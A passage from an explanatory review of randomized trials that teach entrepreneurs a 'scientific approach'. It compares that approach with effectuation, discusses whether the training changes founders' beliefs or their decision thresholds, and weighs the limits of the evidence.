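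Some evidence suggests that theory and testing work best together. In 2024, Valentine, Novelli and Agarwal scored the London founders on how much they theorised and how much they experimented. Among founders who changed direction, those who scored highly on both were more likely to make exactly one radical change, while those who scored highly on only one were less likely to do so. However, founders chose how much to do of each, so other differences between them may explain the pattern. In interviews, some founders described discovering factors missing from their original theory.

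### The scientific approach against effectuation

Gambardella and Messinese compared the scientific approach with effectuation, in which founders start from the means they already have and limit what they can lose. In a 2020 online trial with 308 Italian entrepreneurs, one group learned the scientific approach, another learned effectuation, and a third received general training. Messinese describes the scientific approach as a predictive way of exploring an idea and effectuation as a non-predictive one.

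Training in the scientific approach raised closures by 6.4 points compared with general training (p < 0.05). Effectuation training lowered them by 5.3 points, although the evidence is weaker (p < 0.1). We would expect both effects, because a founder testing a theory looks for reasons to stop, while an effectual founder can respond to bad news by changing her goal or finding another partner.

We can't tell from this which method is better. Suppose ten clinics refuse the software developer's program. A founder using the scientific approach may close the company and save her money. An effectual founder may keep it open and either sell the program to vets or spend another year on a product nobody wants. To compare the methods, we would need to know what the surviving companies eventually earned and what the founders who closed theirs did next.

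On a scale from 0 to 1, founders trained in the scientific approach reported obtaining 0.038 points less information than those who got general training, and founders trained in effectuation reported 0.034 points less. So collecting more evidence doesn't seem to be why trained founders close more often. Their evidence may be more useful, as in the example of the two pilots, or they may demand more before they go ahead.

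### Does the training change beliefs or decision rules?

Åstebro and colleagues distinguish between people's judgments about what will happen, their preferences, and how they combine the two to make a choice. Training could change any of these, and each change could make a founder more likely to close the business.

In Camuffo and colleagues' 2024 model, a founder considers one idea at a time and estimates its probability of success. She commits to the idea if the probability is above a threshold. Otherwise, she switches to another idea if she expects that one to pass, and closes the business if she doesn't. The scientific approach makes her search more efficient, so she finds promising ideas earlier, which should reduce closures. It also teaches her methodic doubt, their term for realising that her theory is only one of several that could be true and may leave something out. She therefore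 raises her threshold, which should increase closures. Since closures went up, Camuffo and colleagues conclude that doubt affects closures more than efficient search does.

But the closures don't show that the threshold moved. Suppose an untrained founder gives the €1 million venture a 0.30 probability of success and commits, because it breaks even at 0.25. A trained founder might close because she has noticed a weakness and lowered her probability to 0.20, or because she still puts it at 0.30 but won't go ahead below 0.35.

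Only the first founder fits the standard Bayesian model, in which the threshold depends on what a founder could gain and lose. Doubts about her theory should lower her probability and leave the threshold at 0.25. A set of priors offers another explanation for the second founder's choice. Suppose learning to doubt replaces her single probability of 0.30 with a range from 0.20 to 0.40. She would then stay out under a cautious rule such as maxmin, because the bottom of the range is below 0.25. An observer who knew only the middle of the range would think she had raised her threshold.

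Some of the group's other work suggests that the training works by changing founders' beliefs about their ideas. *Small changes with big impact*, on the second Milan trial, predicts that the scientific approach will correct both overestimates and underestimates of an idea's value. In an early draft, Coali, Gambardella and Novelli (2022) fitted a mathematical model to two trials and concluded that trained founders value their ideas more conservatively, which they call a debiasing effect. The later finding that trained founders lower their estimates sooner before closing is also consistent with a change in beliefs.

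Even so, lower estimates needn't come from Bayesian updating. A founder might become less optimistic while writing down her theory, before she has any new evidence, because she notices how many things must go right. This may improve her prior, but Bayes' rule doesn't describe the change. Coali and colleagues also found that many founders closed without first lowering their estimates much. This suggests that some closures had little to do with beliefs about the project, perhaps because the founder ran out of money or got a good job offer.

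Researchers could separate the explanations by regularly asking founders in both groups how likely their venture is to succeed, and the lowest probability at which they would continue. Among founders who report the same probability of success and face the same payoffs, trained and untrained founders should close equally often if training changes only beliefs, but trained founders should close more often if it changes the decision rule. Coali (2023) notes that most of the evidence concerns decisions and performance, while few papers study the steps in between. In their 2026 commentary, Camuffo and colleagues list whether the training changes founders' attitudes to risk as an open question.

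### How far does the evidence go?

The trials are good evidence that a course of about 20 hours can change what founders do, but not that founders who follow the method it teaches think like Bayesians. Research assistants scored monthly interviews from 0 to 5 for how scientifically a founder made decisions. Training raised the average score by only 0.32 points, and part of this gain might reflect founders learning to describe their decisions in the language of the course. The direct test would be to compare founders' stated probabilities before and after each piece of evidence, which the researchers didn't do. Novelli adds that some founders resisted updating their beliefs.

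The trials also don't show that the method works under Knightian uncertainty. In the first four, about a fifth of the firms were in information technology and almost as many were in food services. Café owners have many similar cases to go by, while founders inventing a new kind of software may have none. The average effect combines both kinds of venture. Researchers could sort ventures before the training by whether the founder didn't know how likely the outcomes were or didn't know what the outcomes could be, and then compare the effects. The London results come closest to this comparison so far. If early-stage businesses face more uncertainty, the method did worse under greater uncertainty, at least for the first nine months.

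The participants also volunteered for a free business course, so they may be more willing to change their minds than other founders. The instructors knew which method they were teaching. Each instructor taught both groups, and the researchers supervised the sessions, but an instructor who believed in the scientific approach might still have taught it with more enthusiasm.

Camuffo and colleagues warn in the 2026 commentary that much of the evidence comes from a fairly small group of scholars, including themselves, and call for other researchers to run trials. Six of the nine papers they list use data from the same four trials, so counting papers overstates the breadth of the evidence. The entry *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* in FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one successful replication of the 2020 trial, the same group's 2024 paper. FORRT lists no replication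 of the 2024 paper, though someone may have attempted one that isn't in the atlas.
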